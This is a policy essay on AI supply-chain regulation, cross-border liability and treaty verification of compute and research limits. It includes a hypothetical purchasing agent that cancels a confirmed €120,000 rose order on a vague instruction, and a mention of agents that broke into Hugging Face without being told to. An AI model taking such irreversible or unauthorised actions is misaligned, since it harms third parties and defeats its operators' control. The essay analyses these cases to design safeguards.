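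A modifier that neither knows nor can estimate the original model's training compute has to use a fallback threshold. For a model with systemic risk, this is a third of the EU's 10^25 threshold, or about 3.3 × 10^24 operations. In the example, the modifier would reach that threshold with about 1.4 trillion tokens, roughly a tenth of the other amount. A developer that keeps its training figures secret can therefore subject its customers to a stricter test.

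A modifier that crosses the line has to document only its own changes and training data. But if the original model posed systemic risk, the Commission presumes the new version does too, and the modifier must notify the Commission, evaluate the new version and reduce its risks.

The test is a poor guide to how dangerous a modified model is, because it measures how much training the modifier did, and removing safeguards takes very little computing power. The law firm Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) interprets the guidelines as implying that the original developer remains responsible for compliance when a modification falls below the threshold. Orrick identifies an exception for a modifier that markets the model under its own name. Because the one-third figure is only indicative, the Commission could also argue that removing safeguards significantly changes a model's systemic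 risk. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

Control matters as well as computing power. When a customer fine-tunes a model through the developer's service, the developer usually keeps the weights. Under the guidelines, control of the weights is a factor in deciding who made the modification, so the Commission might regard the developer as responsible for a modification the customer ordered.

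### Regulating modifiers directly

Williams, Schuett and Anderljung (2025), in *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers*, propose a test that gives more weight to safeguards. They use "downstream developer" for anyone who modifies another company's model, including by connecting it to tools or building software that lets it act as an agent. The term covers changes that involve no training, which a test based on training compute would miss.

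They compare three approaches a government could take: regulate modifiers directly, require the original developers to guard against risky modifications, or rely on voluntary guidance and existing liability law. Direct regulation lets officials act against a dangerous modification, but there are many modifiers to regulate. Hugging Face hosted more than 900,000 models when they wrote, and many seemed to be modified versions of others. The number of organisations using one Microsoft service that allows modifications grew from about 1,000 to 18,000 during 2023. A start-up might also struggle to pay for compliance, or lack the access to the original model that it would need to test its changes properly.

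Regulating only the original developers keeps the number of companies manageable, but those developers can't predict every modification, and they might respond by banning useful ones or monitoring their customers more closely than necessary. A developer could also set up a subsidiary to do training that the rules forbid it to do itself. Williams and colleagues suggest that regulators could prevent this by holding whoever has economic control responsible.

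They recommend starting with voluntary guidance and including downstream risks in any law on developers. Governments would add duties for modifiers later if modified models caused enough harm. Those duties would apply only if the original model was already regulated and the modifier had knowingly made a significant change to its safeguards or had another reason to think the new version might be unacceptably dangerous. Such a modifier would have to register with an authority and show either that its changes had not raised the risk too far or that it had taken effective precautions.

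This is a better test than the Commission's for deliberate removal of safeguards, because it does not depend on how much computing power the modifier used. It is weaker for accidents, because a modifier that never checks may have no reason to suspect a problem. Williams and colleagues cite research showing that fine-tuning on harmless, widely used data can unintentionally weaken a model's safeguards. They suggest that an explicit warning from the original developer could count as a reason to suspect a problem, so good documentation would also help determine whom the rules cover.

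Their plan to wait for evidence of harm has a similar weakness. They found few confirmed cases of harm from modified models, but suggest that the link may be hard to prove. News reports usually describe how someone misused an AI system, not whether anyone had modified the model inside it. Before deciding whether heavier duties are necessary, governments should therefore require modifiers to record where a model came from and what they changed, so that officials don't treat missing records as evidence of safety.

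### Britain regulates at the point of use

Britain has no equivalent of the EU's supply-chain rules. Its 2023 policy relied on existing regulators, such as the Health and Safety Executive and the Competition and Markets Authority, to adapt five principles to their own sectors, according to IFA Magazine's *Government Statement*. The principles cover safety, transparency, fairness, accountability and people's ability to contest a decision. The government confirmed this approach in 2024 and described it in much the same way to the House of Lords in September 2026.

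The British approach has advantages. A health regulator knows more about patients than a new AI authority would, and it can apply the same standard whether a mistake comes from a chatbot or a doctor. It also does not need to define a frontier model or update a compute threshold. The government wanted to avoid "unnecessary blanket rules" that ignore how people use a technology, according to SCL's *UK government publishes response to AI White Paper*.

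A hospital regulator can usually give orders only to hospitals. If a fault in an American model affects hospitals, banks and schools, several British regulators may each investigate part of the problem, but none has authority over the developer. Some uses, such as an AI agent that buys stock for a wholesaler, have no obvious regulator. In 2024 the British government expected to need binding measures for the most capable models eventually, but said it would not "rush to regulate". More than two years later, Britain still has no such law. It could keep its sector regulators and add a short list of duties for developers, including a duty to give those regulators the information they need.

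### Tools for sharing responsibility

Most of the practical tools depend on the developer keeping the model on its own servers, and they work much less well once the developer has published the weights.

| Tool | With a hosted model | With an open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation | The developer updates it for every customer | It still helps, but later modifiers may not update it |
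| Terms of use | The developer can close an offender's account | The developer can sue an offender, if it can find one |
| Customer checks | The developer can check buyers before offering risky features | A check fails once someone passes on a copy |
| Activity records | The developer and the deployer can each keep some | Only whoever runs the model can keep them |
| Incident notices | The developer can warn every customer | It can publish a warning, but does not know who has a copy |
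| Withdrawal of access | The developer can act at once | The developer cannot recall downloaded copies |

Customer checks resemble those that banks make before opening an account. Anthropic already offers the less restricted form of its latest model only to approved organisations. Williams and colleagues suggest that developers could also check customers before letting them do extensive fine-tuning, and refuse those that had broken the rules with another model. Developers would need a shared register of earlier offences, and a company should be able to challenge its entry. The checks should depend on what the customer wants to do, so a bakery that wants help writing menus should not need the same proof of identity as a laboratory working with viruses.

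Activity records should show what a person asked an agent to do, which tools the agent used and who approved any important step. The developer of a hosted model can see the requests that reach its servers but often can't see what happens afterwards in the customer's software, so the deployer should keep the full record. Williams and colleagues warn that storing users' conversations for long periods would threaten privacy. A rule could require developers to keep only what they need to detect misuse, and deployers to keep detailed records only of actions with serious consequences.

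Developers, modifiers and deployers need to notify each other of incidents. If a deployer finds that its agent is ignoring spending limits, it needs to tell the modifier and the developer, because thousands of other companies may be using the same model. The developer should then warn all of those companies. Contracts need to name a person at each company to receive these notices, since a warning sent to a general sales address may go unread for days.

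A developer can withdraw access quickly, but doing so can cause harm. A hospital that depends on a model may have to cancel appointments if the service stops without warning. Except in an emergency, the developer should give notice and start by removing the dangerous function. Deployers in important services should have a way to keep working without the model.

Even customer checks have limited value for open-weight models. The EU's guidelines let a developer verify users without losing the model's open-source status, provided the checks do not unfairly discriminate, for example by country of origin. But an open-source licence must allow people to share the model, so the first approved user can lawfully publish it for everyone else. The licence cannot ban harmful uses either, because the guidelines allow only conditions such as giving credit and sharing on similar terms. A frontier developer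 loses little by giving up open-source status to add such a ban, since models with systemic risk do not qualify for the AI Act's open-source exemptions. Enforcing the ban against people who download the model anonymously is much harder than adding it.

The best replacement for these controls is a stricter decision about whether to publish a model's weights. Before publishing, a developer should test what others could cheaply turn the model into, and leave a margin for improvements it has not thought of. Williams and colleagues cite a study in which most methods of improving a finished model raised its test scores more than a fivefold increase in training compute would have. If a model comes close to a dangerous capability before anyone has modified it, the developer should not publish its weights.

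After a developer publishes a model, some duties can move to other companies. Platforms that distribute models can remove dangerous versions and warn users who downloaded them. Cloud companies can check customers who want to run a model at large scale. Deployers can take precautions that work with any model, such as a spending limit enforced by the bank. None of these measures will stop a criminal who runs a copy on private machines, so the decision before publication matters most.

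### A purchasing agent in four countries

Suppose an American developer trains a frontier model and sells access to it. A software company in Singapore uses the developer's service to fine-tune the model on purchasing records. The company connects the model to email and ordering software and sells the result under its own brand as a purchasing agent. A German flower wholesaler uses the agent to place and cancel orders.

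In early February, an employee of the wholesaler tells the agent to "cut what we're spending on roses this week". She wants it to look for cheaper suppliers for new orders, but it cancels a confirmed order for 400,000 roses from a grower in Kenya, who has already harvested them. At 30 cents a rose, the grower loses €120,000.

An investigation finds that the developer's tests had shown that the model sometimes treated vague instructions as permission for drastic steps, but the model's documentation did not mention this. The Singaporean company had trained the agent to save money, which made it less likely to ask before acting, but had not tested for that change. The German wholesaler had let the agent cancel orders of any size without approval. Regardless of who should compensate the grower, each party should have had its own duties before the event.

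| Party | What it controls | What it should have had to do |
|---|---|---|
| American developer | The weights and the fine-tuning service | Test the model with vague instructions, including after typical fine-tuning; tell customers about the fault; watch for fine-tuning that weakens safeguards |
| Singaporean modifier | The new training, the tools and the default settings | Compare the agent's behaviour before and after training; make it ask before irreversible actions; pass on the developer's warnings and document its own changes |
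| German deployer | The agent's permissions and the staff who use it | Limit what the agent can cancel; require a person to approve large cancellations; train staff; keep records and report problems |
| Employee using the agent | The instruction | Follow the training, say clearly what she wants and read any request for approval |

The employee has the lightest duty, because busy people often give vague instructions and all three companies could have expected this. The wholesaler had the easiest remedy, which was to require a buyer to approve large cancellations. A review might take two minutes, and the buyer would probably have noticed that the roses were due to ship. That does not excuse the developer, because the wholesaler might have required approval from the start if it had known about the fault.

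Today's EU law would require little of this. The American developer would count as the model's provider, because the Singaporean company put the model into a product sold in Germany. The developer would have to document the model and manage any systemic risk, but could avoid these duties by clearly excluding the European market in its terms. If the Singaporean company sold the agent in Germany anyway, the guidelines would treat it as the provider, although it would lack the training records it needed to comply. If the developer did not exclude Europe, the Singaporean company would not count as a model provider, because its fine-tuning would fall far below the one-third threshold. It would have to make sure that people dealing directly with the agent knew it was an AI system, but the grower would not learn from that alone whom to call about a mistaken cancellation.

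Buying flowers is not on the Act's list of high-risk uses, so the rules on human oversight, records and incident reports would not apply to the wholesaler even after December 2027. Its main duty under the Act would be to help its staff understand AI. The list is based mostly on the field in which a company uses AI, but the danger here came from the agent's power to cancel a contract without asking anyone. An international rule could instead require approval and records whenever an agent can spend large sums, end contracts or take other actions that are hard to undo.

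If the developer had published the model's weights, it could not have watched the fine-tuning or known that the Singaporean company needed a warning. It would still have had to test for the fault and publish its findings. The Singaporean company would have had to look for those findings and do more testing itself. The wholesaler's duties would have stayed the same.

American, Singaporean and German regulators could each enforce these duties against the company in their own country. Kenya's regulator would have no company in the chain to inspect, so a treaty should let it ask the other three to investigate and should require them to share what they find.

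## Compensating harm across borders

Regulators in the United States, Singapore and Germany could fine the companies responsible for the cancelled roses, but the fines would go to governments, and the Kenyan grower would still have lost €120,000. To recover the money, the grower needs a legal claim against somebody who can pay.

The grower's easiest claim is for breach of contract. The wholesaler confirmed an order, and a court would probably treat the agent's cancellation as the wholesaler's own act, so the grower would not have to explain how the agent worked. But the claim is worth only as much as the wholesaler can pay, and many victims, such as someone who installs a harmful software package that an agent published, have no contract with any company in the chain.

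### Four ways to assign liability

Under fault-based liability, victims must prove that the defendant was careless and that the carelessness caused their loss. The Trump America AI Act, a US Senate discussion draft from March 2026, takes this approach. It would give developers and deployers a duty of care to prevent foreseeable harm, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026). A fault rule rewards precautions that a court would recognise, such as a deployer's spending limit, but it works badly when outsiders cannot see which precautions a developer failed to take.

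Suppose a $2 million test would cut the chance of a $100 million accident from 5% to 1%. The test would reduce the expected harm by $4 million, so the developer ought to run it. If victims could always prove that the developer had skipped the test, skipping it would cost the developer an expected $5 million (5% of $100 million), so it would run the test. If they could prove it in only one case out of four, the expected cost would fall to $1.25 million, and the developer would save money by skipping the test.

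Under strict liability, victims do not have to prove carelessness, but they still have to show that the product or activity caused their loss. Most product liability laws also require them to show a defect. In the example, the developer would expect to pay $5 million without the test and $3 million with it, including the cost of the test, so it would run the test. It would also pay for accidents that no reasonable precaution would have stopped, which gives it a reason to delay a release whose risks outweigh its value. A model bill for American states from the Future of Life Institute (2026), an organisation that campaigns on AI risk, would apply strict liability to catastrophic harm from frontier models, without requiring victims to prove a defect. If only the developer is liable, though, deployers have less reason to be careful.

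Joint and several liability lets a victim collect the full loss from any liable defendant, who can then pursue the others for their shares. It can accompany either a fault rule or a strict liability rule, and the victim has to prove whatever that rule requires. Suppose a court finds the developer responsible for 50% of a $1 million loss, the modifier for 30% and the deployer for 20%. The victim can collect the whole $1 million from any of them. If the modifier is bankrupt, the developer and deployer cover its $300,000 share, so the victim doesn't lose that money.

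Companies therefore have a reason to check whom they do business with. A powerful developer may try to push the cost onto its customers by contract. A second model bill from the Future of Life Institute (2026) combines joint liability with a ban on such contracts.

A law can also channel all liability to one party, which pays even if somebody else made the mistake. The victim then has to prove only that the activity caused the loss, not which company in the chain was to blame. One company buys the insurance, which avoids having several companies pay to insure the same risk. But the other companies then have much less reason to take care, unless the liable company makes precautions a condition of doing business with them.

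### The law in December 2026

The EU's revised law on defective products, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), covers products placed on the market after 8 December 2026. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put it into national law. Products already on sale by then stay under the 1985 directive, so the new rules will probably not apply to today's frontier models unless their developers substantially modify them.

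The new directive expressly counts software as a product. It imposes strict liability, but an injured person must still prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, a court must presume the defect or the causal link once the claimant shows that it is likely. The defendant can rebut the presumption.

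If a hospital's AI system gave a patient the wrong dose because of a fault in its underlying model, the patient could claim against the system's manufacturer and, normally, the model's developer as the manufacturer of a defective component. The two would be jointly and severally liable. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, the importer and the manufacturer's authorised representative are also liable. Anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the manufacturer's control and then supplies it is treated as its manufacturer. The patient's rights cannot be removed by contract.

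The Kenyan grower gets nothing from this directive, because it does not cover a company's lost sale. Only natural persons can claim for harm they suffer, and only for death, injury, damage to property not used exclusively for professional purposes, or the loss of data not used for professional purposes.

A developer also escapes liability if it proves that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge available while the developer controlled the product. This defence could matter a great deal for AI, because the science of evaluating models is young. But the standard is objective, so a developer cannot escape liability just because its own tests were weak. Member states may keep existing rules that exclude the defence, and may exclude it for specific categories of products if they can justify doing so.

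The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive in 2022 to help victims bring fault-based claims. In February 2025 it announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw "no foreseeable agreement", and it confirmed the decision that July (Euronews, 2025). The European Parliament's *AI liability directive* reports that the withdrawal became official in October and that one of the Parliament's committees had called the proposal premature and unnecessary. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, argued that the directive would have led to fragmented rules across the member states (IPWatchdog, *EU Commission Confirms that SEP Regulation, AI Liability Directive are Officially Scrapped*, 2025). But without it, fault-based claims still depend on 27 national laws.

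The February announcement followed the Paris summit, where the American vice-president, JD Vance, criticised European regulation of AI. Verfassungsblog's *Anatomy of a Fall* (2025) suggests that American opposition may have influenced the Commission, but notes that the proposal was already in trouble.

The United States has no federal liability law for frontier AI, but the draft Safe and Accountable Federal Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence (SAFE AI) Act would introduce one. It would hold developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties, according to Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) in *The strongest AI bills yet*. That description fits the break-in at Hugging Face, where nobody had told the agents to attack. Such liability would also help victims of future break-ins, who might otherwise struggle to prove that a developer should have expected its agents'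 behavior.

Two Democrats and one Republican published the text as a discussion draft on 2 December, so it is not yet a bill before Congress. Most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months. The draft would also impose civil penalties for violations, according to *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026).

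### From a court to the money

A Kenyan grower with a good claim must first find a court with power over the defendant. German courts can hear a case against the German wholesaler, and courts in the state where the American developer has its headquarters can hear one against the developer. An American judge may dismiss the case if another country's courts are clearly better placed to hear it. A Kenyan court might agree to hear the claim because the loss happened in Kenya, but the developer could ignore the summons.

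Some laws let victims sue a company closer to home than the developer, such as the importer under the EU's directive. In the United States, the AI LEAD Act, which two senators introduced in September 2025, could make a deployer stand in for a developer that is insolvent or beyond the court's jurisdiction, according to Leake & Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers*. The deployer could then try to recover the developer's share. If the developer is solvent and within the court's jurisdiction, a deployer that did nothing wrong could ask to be dismissed from the case, according to Mondaq's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards For AI Systems*.

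The court then has to choose which country's law to apply. In a claim for harm outside a contract, a German court normally applies the law of the country where the damage occurred, which here would probably be Kenya. In a contract claim, it normally applies the law of the seller's country, which is again Kenya, unless the contract specifies another. An American court would follow its own state's rules and might choose differently. The developer's terms of service may specify Californian law, but the grower never agreed to them.

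The evidence is in three countries. The wholesaler has the agent's records, the Singaporean company has the fine-tuning data, and the developer has the test results that revealed the fault. An American court can order a company within its district to produce documents for a case abroad, but it does not have to. Under the EU's directive, a claimant with a plausible case can demand relevant evidence, and the court presumes a defect if the defendant fails to provide it. A treaty could extend that rule to foreign claimants. It could also require developers to keep the exact version of a model involved in a serious incident, because an update could otherwise replace it before an expert had examined it.

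Finally, the grower has to collect the money. No treaty obliges American courts to enforce a Kenyan judgment, and they can refuse if they think the Kenyan court had no jurisdiction over the developer. German courts normally ask whether Kenya would enforce a German judgment in return. The grower must therefore choose between suing at home, where the case is easier to bring but the judgment is harder to enforce, and hiring lawyers to sue in the country where the developer keeps its assets. For a loss of €120,000, suing abroad may not be worth the cost.

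### Nuclear power, oil spills and satellites

States have written treaties to remove these obstacles in other dangerous industries. Many of the amounts below are in special drawing rights (SDR), an International Monetary Fund unit based on several currencies. The conversions assume $1.40 to the SDR.

| Treaty | Who pays first | First payer's limit | Further money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vienna Convention on nuclear damage, as revised in 1997 | The operator, though its state may supply up to half of the minimum | At least 300 million SDR ($420 million) | None under this convention |
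| Paris Convention on nuclear liability, with its Brussels supplement, as revised in 2004 | The operator | At least €700 million | Public money, up to a total of €1.5 billion |
| 1992 conventions on oil pollution | The tanker's owner | 4.51 to 89.77 million SDR ($6.3 million to $126 million), by ship size | A fund, up to a total of 203 million SDR ($284 million), or 750 million SDR ($1.05 billion) where a state has joined a supplementary fund |
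| 1972 Space Liability Convention | The launching state | None | None |

The nuclear conventions make the operator of a power plant strictly liable and protect everyone else from liability, including the company that designed the reactor. The operator can recover money only from a supplier whose written contract with it provides for this, or from an individual who meant to cause the damage. The operator must have insurance or other financial security, and its state must cover any shortfall up to the operator's liability limit. Normally only the courts of the country where the accident happened can hear claims, and the other countries in the convention must enforce their judgments.

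Drafters of an AI treaty could follow the nuclear liability conventions by making one party liable, requiring that party to hold insurance or other financial security, and specifying which courts hear claims. They would have to choose the liable party carefully. The closest equivalent of a nuclear plant operator is the deployer, so copying the conventions exactly would shield the developer and leave a business that uses a faulty model, such as a flower wholesaler, to pay for the harm. An AI incident also has no obvious location, so the treaty should give jurisdiction to the country where the victim suffers the loss.

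The oil conventions already make a tanker's owner strictly liable and let victims claim directly from its insurer. The owner must have insurance if the ship carries more than 2,000 tonnes of oil as cargo. If the owner cannot pay, or the damage exceeds the owner's liability limit, a shared fund pays. Companies that receive more than 150,000 tonnes of oil by sea in a year finance the fund through levies, so the industry that benefits from the transport helps pay for the damage.

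The fund can pay even when nobody can identify the tanker, as long as the claimant proves the oil came from one. This rule would suit AI particularly well. For several days after the July break-in, Hugging Face did not know whose agents had attacked it, and a criminal running a downloaded model may never be found. A victim could claim from an AI fund by proving that an AI agent caused the harm, without knowing who ran it. The oil fund's limit on total compensation is still a weakness. After the tanker Prestige sank off Spain in 2002, claims were so far above the limit then in force that the fund at first paid only 15% of each established loss.

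The space convention makes a state liable, without limit, for damage that its space objects cause on the ground, even if a private company launched them. The victim's government brings the claim. If the two states cannot agree within a year, either can ask for a claims commission, but its decision is binding only if both agreed beforehand to accept it. In 1978 a nuclear-powered Soviet satellite scattered debris over northern Canada. Canada claimed about C$6 million, and the Soviet Union paid C$3 million in 1981.

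State liability would give the American government a direct financial reason to supervise its laboratories, and the United States and China both belong to the space convention. But their companies' AI agents carry out far more tasks every day than either country launches space objects, and neither government is likely to accept unlimited liability for all those tasks. A Kenyan grower would also need its government to be willing to confront a more powerful one. State liability is therefore better suited to rare disasters, as a last resort after insurance and a fund.

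### Who pays for a $10 million loss

Suppose the German wholesaler is much larger than in the original example, and its agent cancels orders from several Kenyan growers. The growers lose $9 million on the roses, and another $1 million because they can't afford to plant their next crop. The wholesaler can pay $2 million before it goes bankrupt.

The table compares the growers' position today with two treaty schemes. The first channels liability to the developer, with insurance at the Vienna Convention's minimum. The second makes the deployer's insurer pay up to the oil conventions' smallest limit, and then draws on a fund that developers finance. Both assume that the treaty counts the price of the roses as damage but excludes the next crop as too indirect a loss.

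| | Today, with only a contract claim | Nuclear model, adapted to developers | Oil model |
|---|---|---|---|
| American developer | $0 | $9 million, from its insurer | A share of the fund's levies |
| Singaporean modifier | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| German wholesaler | $2 million | $0 | $6.3 million, from its insurer |
| Shared fund | None | None | $2.7 million |
| Loss left with the growers | $8 million | $1 million | $1 million |

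Most of the improvement in compensation comes from compulsory insurance, because a bankrupt company's insurer can still pay. Compensation also depends on how a treaty defines damage. The nuclear conventions largely leave purely financial losses to the law of the court hearing the case, so if an AI treaty copied their definition, victims with only financial losses might recover nothing.

The oil model gives the wholesaler the better incentive to take precautions. The wholesaler's insurer would probably ask whether a person approves large cancellations, and charge more if nobody does. Under the nuclear model, the developer would have to require that approval through its terms of use. Neither scheme charges the Singaporean company, although its training made the fault worse. A treaty could let the insurers and the fund recover money from a company whose carelessness contributed to the loss.

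Insurance of this size would be excessive for a shop that uses a chatbot to answer questions. An AI treaty could require it only when an agent can commit large sums or control something dangerous, just as the oil conventions require it only for larger cargoes.

### Losses no developer could pay

A catastrophe could cost more than any developer owns. Suppose a company worth $100 billion runs a 1-in-1,000 risk of causing $10 trillion of damage. The expected harm is $10 billion, but the company can lose at most its $100 billion, so its expected loss is only $100 million. Liability therefore gives it only a hundredth of the incentive it should have to reduce the risk.

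Insurance and funds help victims, but they don't close a gap of that size. Japan's law made the owner of the Fukushima nuclear plant liable without limit and required ¥120 billion of cover for the site. Compensation for the 2011 disaster has passed ¥10 trillion, more than 80 times the required cover, and the company could pay only because a state-backed body financed it. Gabriel Weil, an American law professor, suggests that courts award extra damages after smaller accidents that reveal a risk of catastrophe, while the developer can still pay. That would improve incentives if a smaller accident comes first. For the worst risks, governments still need tests and limits that apply before harm occurs.

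Caps on liability weaken deterrence in the same way. If the cap is $420 million and an accident would cost $4.2 billion, a precaution that makes the accident one percentage point less likely is worth $42 million to society but only $4.2 million to the developer, who would refuse to spend $10 million on it. Defenders of caps reply that insurers need a maximum figure before they will offer cover. The oil conventions remove the cap if the owner acted recklessly and knew that damage would probably result, but victims can rarely prove that. Japan's approach is better for AI because it fixes the amount of insurance and leaves the operator's liability unlimited. The insurer knows the most it can lose, and the operator's other assets remain at risk.

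Strict liability raises a different problem for open-weight developers, who cannot monitor or recall copies of their models and may earn nothing from them. They could face claims from around the world for what strangers do with their models, and might stop publishing weights that help researchers and small companies. An article in Lawfare argues that strict liability would not hold back innovation in general, because developers would pay only for the harm they cause, so a system that creates more value than harm should still be profitable. This is less convincing for open-weight models, because most of the value goes to people who never pay the developer.

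The EU's directive offers partial relief by exempting free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. A hobbyist would qualify, but a company that publishes weights to promote its paid services might not. The Future of Life Institute's product liability bill would instead excuse a developer when a third party has altered its model substantially and unforeseeably. That seems fair when a criminal has rebuilt a harmless model, but it should not protect a frontier developer if anyone could predictably remove its model's safeguards for a few hundred dollars.

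## Checking compliance and responding to breaches

Rules meant to prevent harm work only if each government has good reason to believe that the others are keeping them. Diplomats use the term "verification" for the methods that provide this confidence. Verification under a treaty may need to cover four things.

| What to check | Main methods | What they can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Has the state passed the required law? | Reading the statute; counting inspections and penalties | A law that nobody enforces; a secret exemption for the armed forces |
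| Has the developer declared its models? | Comparing declarations with chip purchases, cloud bills and electricity use; protecting staff who report a hidden model | Models trained abroad, on smuggled chips, or with too little computing power to stand out |
| Did training stay within the limit? | Chip inventories; sensors and inspectors in data centres; rerunning part of a declared training job | Clusters that nobody has found; one training run split among several sites |
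| Did research and use stay within the rules? | Interviews, resident auditors, code review, monitoring of requests to models, whistleblowers | Small experiments; ideas that people carry in their heads; disguised requests |

A treaty that only obliges developers to test their models requires checking laws and declarations. Capping training as well requires monitoring chips, and banning certain research requires monitoring people, which is far more intrusive.

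Comparing records with declarations can reveal a gap without explaining it. Suppose a developer paid for enough chip time to perform 6 × 10^25 operations, but its declared models account for only 2 × 10^25. Failed experiments and serving customers might explain the rest, or the developer might have trained an undeclared model. An inspector would need the data centre's logs to find out which.

### A draft treaty to halt superintelligence

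Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, wrote a complete treaty text with much stricter rules than any government has proposed. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California, and think that developers are not on track to make superintelligence safe. Their treaty would halt progress towards it, possibly for decades. It sets these limits on training:

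- **Below 10^22 operations**, anyone may train a model without permission.
- **Between 10^22 and 10^24**, a developer needs approval and accepts monitoring.
- **Above 10^24**, training is illegal.
- **For models that already exist**, further training above 10^23 is illegal.

The treaty would cap training at 10^24 operations, a tenth of the EU's threshold for systemic risk. Companies have already passed that limit. The Chinese company DeepSeek, for example, used about 3 × 10^24 operations to train its V3 model. Scher and colleagues set the limit low because training methods keep improving, which lets developers achieve more with the same number of operations.

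A developer seeking approval for a training run would have to show inspectors its training code and data. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would check that the run used only techniques on an agreed list, and both would have to approve it in writing. A technical body could make exceptions, for instance for medical technology or self-driving cars.

The treaty measures computing capacity in H100s, which are AI chips made by the American company Nvidia. Within 120 days, each country would have to declare every cluster with more computing capacity than 16 H100s and bring it into a monitored facility. Owners would keep their chips, though some would have to move them to a larger data centre and use them remotely. Countries would update their registers every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving chips.

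Inspectors would use cameras, measure power and network traffic, and rerun some declared jobs to see whether the results matched. They could also slow the connections between chips, because training needs much faster connections than running a finished model does. If inspectors could not tell what a group of chips was doing, the owner would have to switch the chips off. Monitoring of new chips would begin at the factory, which is feasible because the Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced processors. However, Scher and colleagues acknowledge that China is building its own supply chain.

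The treaty would also ban research that makes general-purpose models much more capable or cheaper to train, as well as research into better AI chips. Work on specific applications, such as drug discovery, would remain legal.

Members would normally not sell AI chips, or the machines that make them, to countries that did not join. Those countries could still rent monitored chips in member countries. As a last resort, members could sabotage or bomb facilities where any country, member or not, was trying to build superintelligence.

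Scher and colleagues admit that under their treaty the world would lose useful AI capabilities, the United States would give up its lead, and industry and financial markets would suffer. They add that inspections might leak secrets and that governments could abuse their new powers over researchers and computers. They also accept that the political will for such a treaty does not exist, and they describe their numbers as guesses.

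Their treaty concentrates on training because, in August 2025, existing models did not seem capable enough to contribute much to building superintelligence. That assumption is weaker now that AI has begun to speed up AI research considerably, as METR's estimate for Anthropic shows. A treaty signed today would probably also have to monitor what people ask existing models to do, which the authors expect to be more invasive than monitoring training and perhaps impossible to do reliably.

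A government that wants only mandatory testing could still borrow the chip register, since it would help inspectors find undeclared models.

### The smallest cluster worth monitoring

The choice of 16 chips follows from how long a cluster would take to reach the limit:

time in seconds = training operations ÷ (number of chips × operations per second per chip)

If each H100 sustains about 4 × 10^14 operations a second, 16 of them would need 10^24 ÷ (16 × 4 × 10^14) ≈ 1.6 × 10^8 seconds, or about five years, to perform 10^24 operations. With 10,000 chips, it would take 2.5 × 10^5 seconds, or about three days.

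The table gives the results for several cluster sizes and the power the chips alone would use at 700 watts each. The last column gives Scher and colleagues' view of how hard such clusters are to find.

| H100s | Time to 10^22 | Time to 10^24 | Electricity | Finding the cluster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 18 days | 5 years | 11 kilowatts | Very difficult |
| 100 | 3 days | 9.5 months | 70 kilowatts | Difficult |
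| 1,000 | 7 hours | 29 days | 700 kilowatts | Uncertain |
| 10,000 | 42 minutes | 3 days | 7 megawatts | Fairly easy |

A regime that could find only clusters of 10,000 or more chips would not enforce a limit of 10^24 operations, because a hidden cluster of 1,000 chips could break it in a month. The smallest cluster worth monitoring depends on how long a violator could expect to stay hidden. In a year, about 80 chips could reach 10^24 operations, about 800 could reach the EU's threshold of 10^25, and about 8,000 could reach California's threshold of 10^26. Rules that apply only to the largest models are therefore much easier to verify, because a violator would need a data centre that satellites and electricity records would probably reveal.

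Five years is also a high estimate of the time 16 chips would need. Scher and colleagues estimate two years, assuming that a violator would use less precise arithmetic, which H100s perform faster, and would keep the chips busier. A violator might also link several small clusters. At the five-year rate, ten groups of 16 chips would take six months if they could work together efficiently. The treaty therefore bans research into training across scattered sites.

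Better chips make clusters easier to hide. Because the treaty counts computing capacity, four chips that are each four times as fast as an H100 would count as 16 H100s. The legal limit would still work, but the four chips would take up less space than 16 H100s and probably use less electricity.

Better algorithms are a bigger problem. If they cut the operations needed for training by a factor of three each year, after three years a developer could match today's 10^24-operation model with about 3.7 × 10^22 operations. Sixteen H100s could do that in 67 days. To keep the original five-year delay, officials would have to monitor anyone with the computing power of a single H100. At the fastest published estimate of progress, 60-fold a year, 16 H100s could match the model after one year with a month of training.

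Chip inventories also start out incomplete. Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers have probably brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China. Even the lower figure is enough for more than 6,000 clusters of 16. Sales records can show who first bought a smuggled chip, but not who has it now.

### Checking research

As algorithms improve, a treaty could lower its limits every year, until it had to regulate ordinary computers, or it could restrict the research that produces better algorithms. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) examines 28 ways to support restrictions on research.

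Chip monitoring alone would miss much of this research. Scher cites a study of the innovations behind two leading models, DeepSeek-V3 and Meta's Llama 3. Developers needed fewer than eight H100s for about half of those innovations, well below the 16-chip threshold. Such a project might use 10^21 operations in total, which eight chips could perform in less than four days.

Many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so a violator would eventually want to test them on a bigger cluster. If that cluster were monitored, inspectors could review the training code for unfamiliar methods. Software could do most of the review and report only suspected violations, which would protect trade secrets. But someone would have to check that the developer submits the code it actually runs, and inspectors would still miss methods used only in a hidden data centre.

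Inspectors could also interview researchers. Scher estimates that perhaps tens of thousands of people have the skills to advance frontier AI, which is few enough for an interview programme. Resident auditors could work inside the main companies, as inspectors have done at every US nuclear power plant since 1978. Signed statements from employees would cost little, but a determined violator would lie. Lie detectors are too unreliable to prove anything.

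Scher has most confidence in intelligence agencies and whistleblowers to detect secret projects. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays people who report financial crime between 10% and 30% of the money it collects, and has paid more than $2 billion since 2010. A treaty could offer similar rewards, but it would also need to offer asylum to whistleblowers and their families, because a government running a secret project cannot be trusted to protect the person who exposes it. Rewards also attract false reports, so inspectors would need other evidence before acting.

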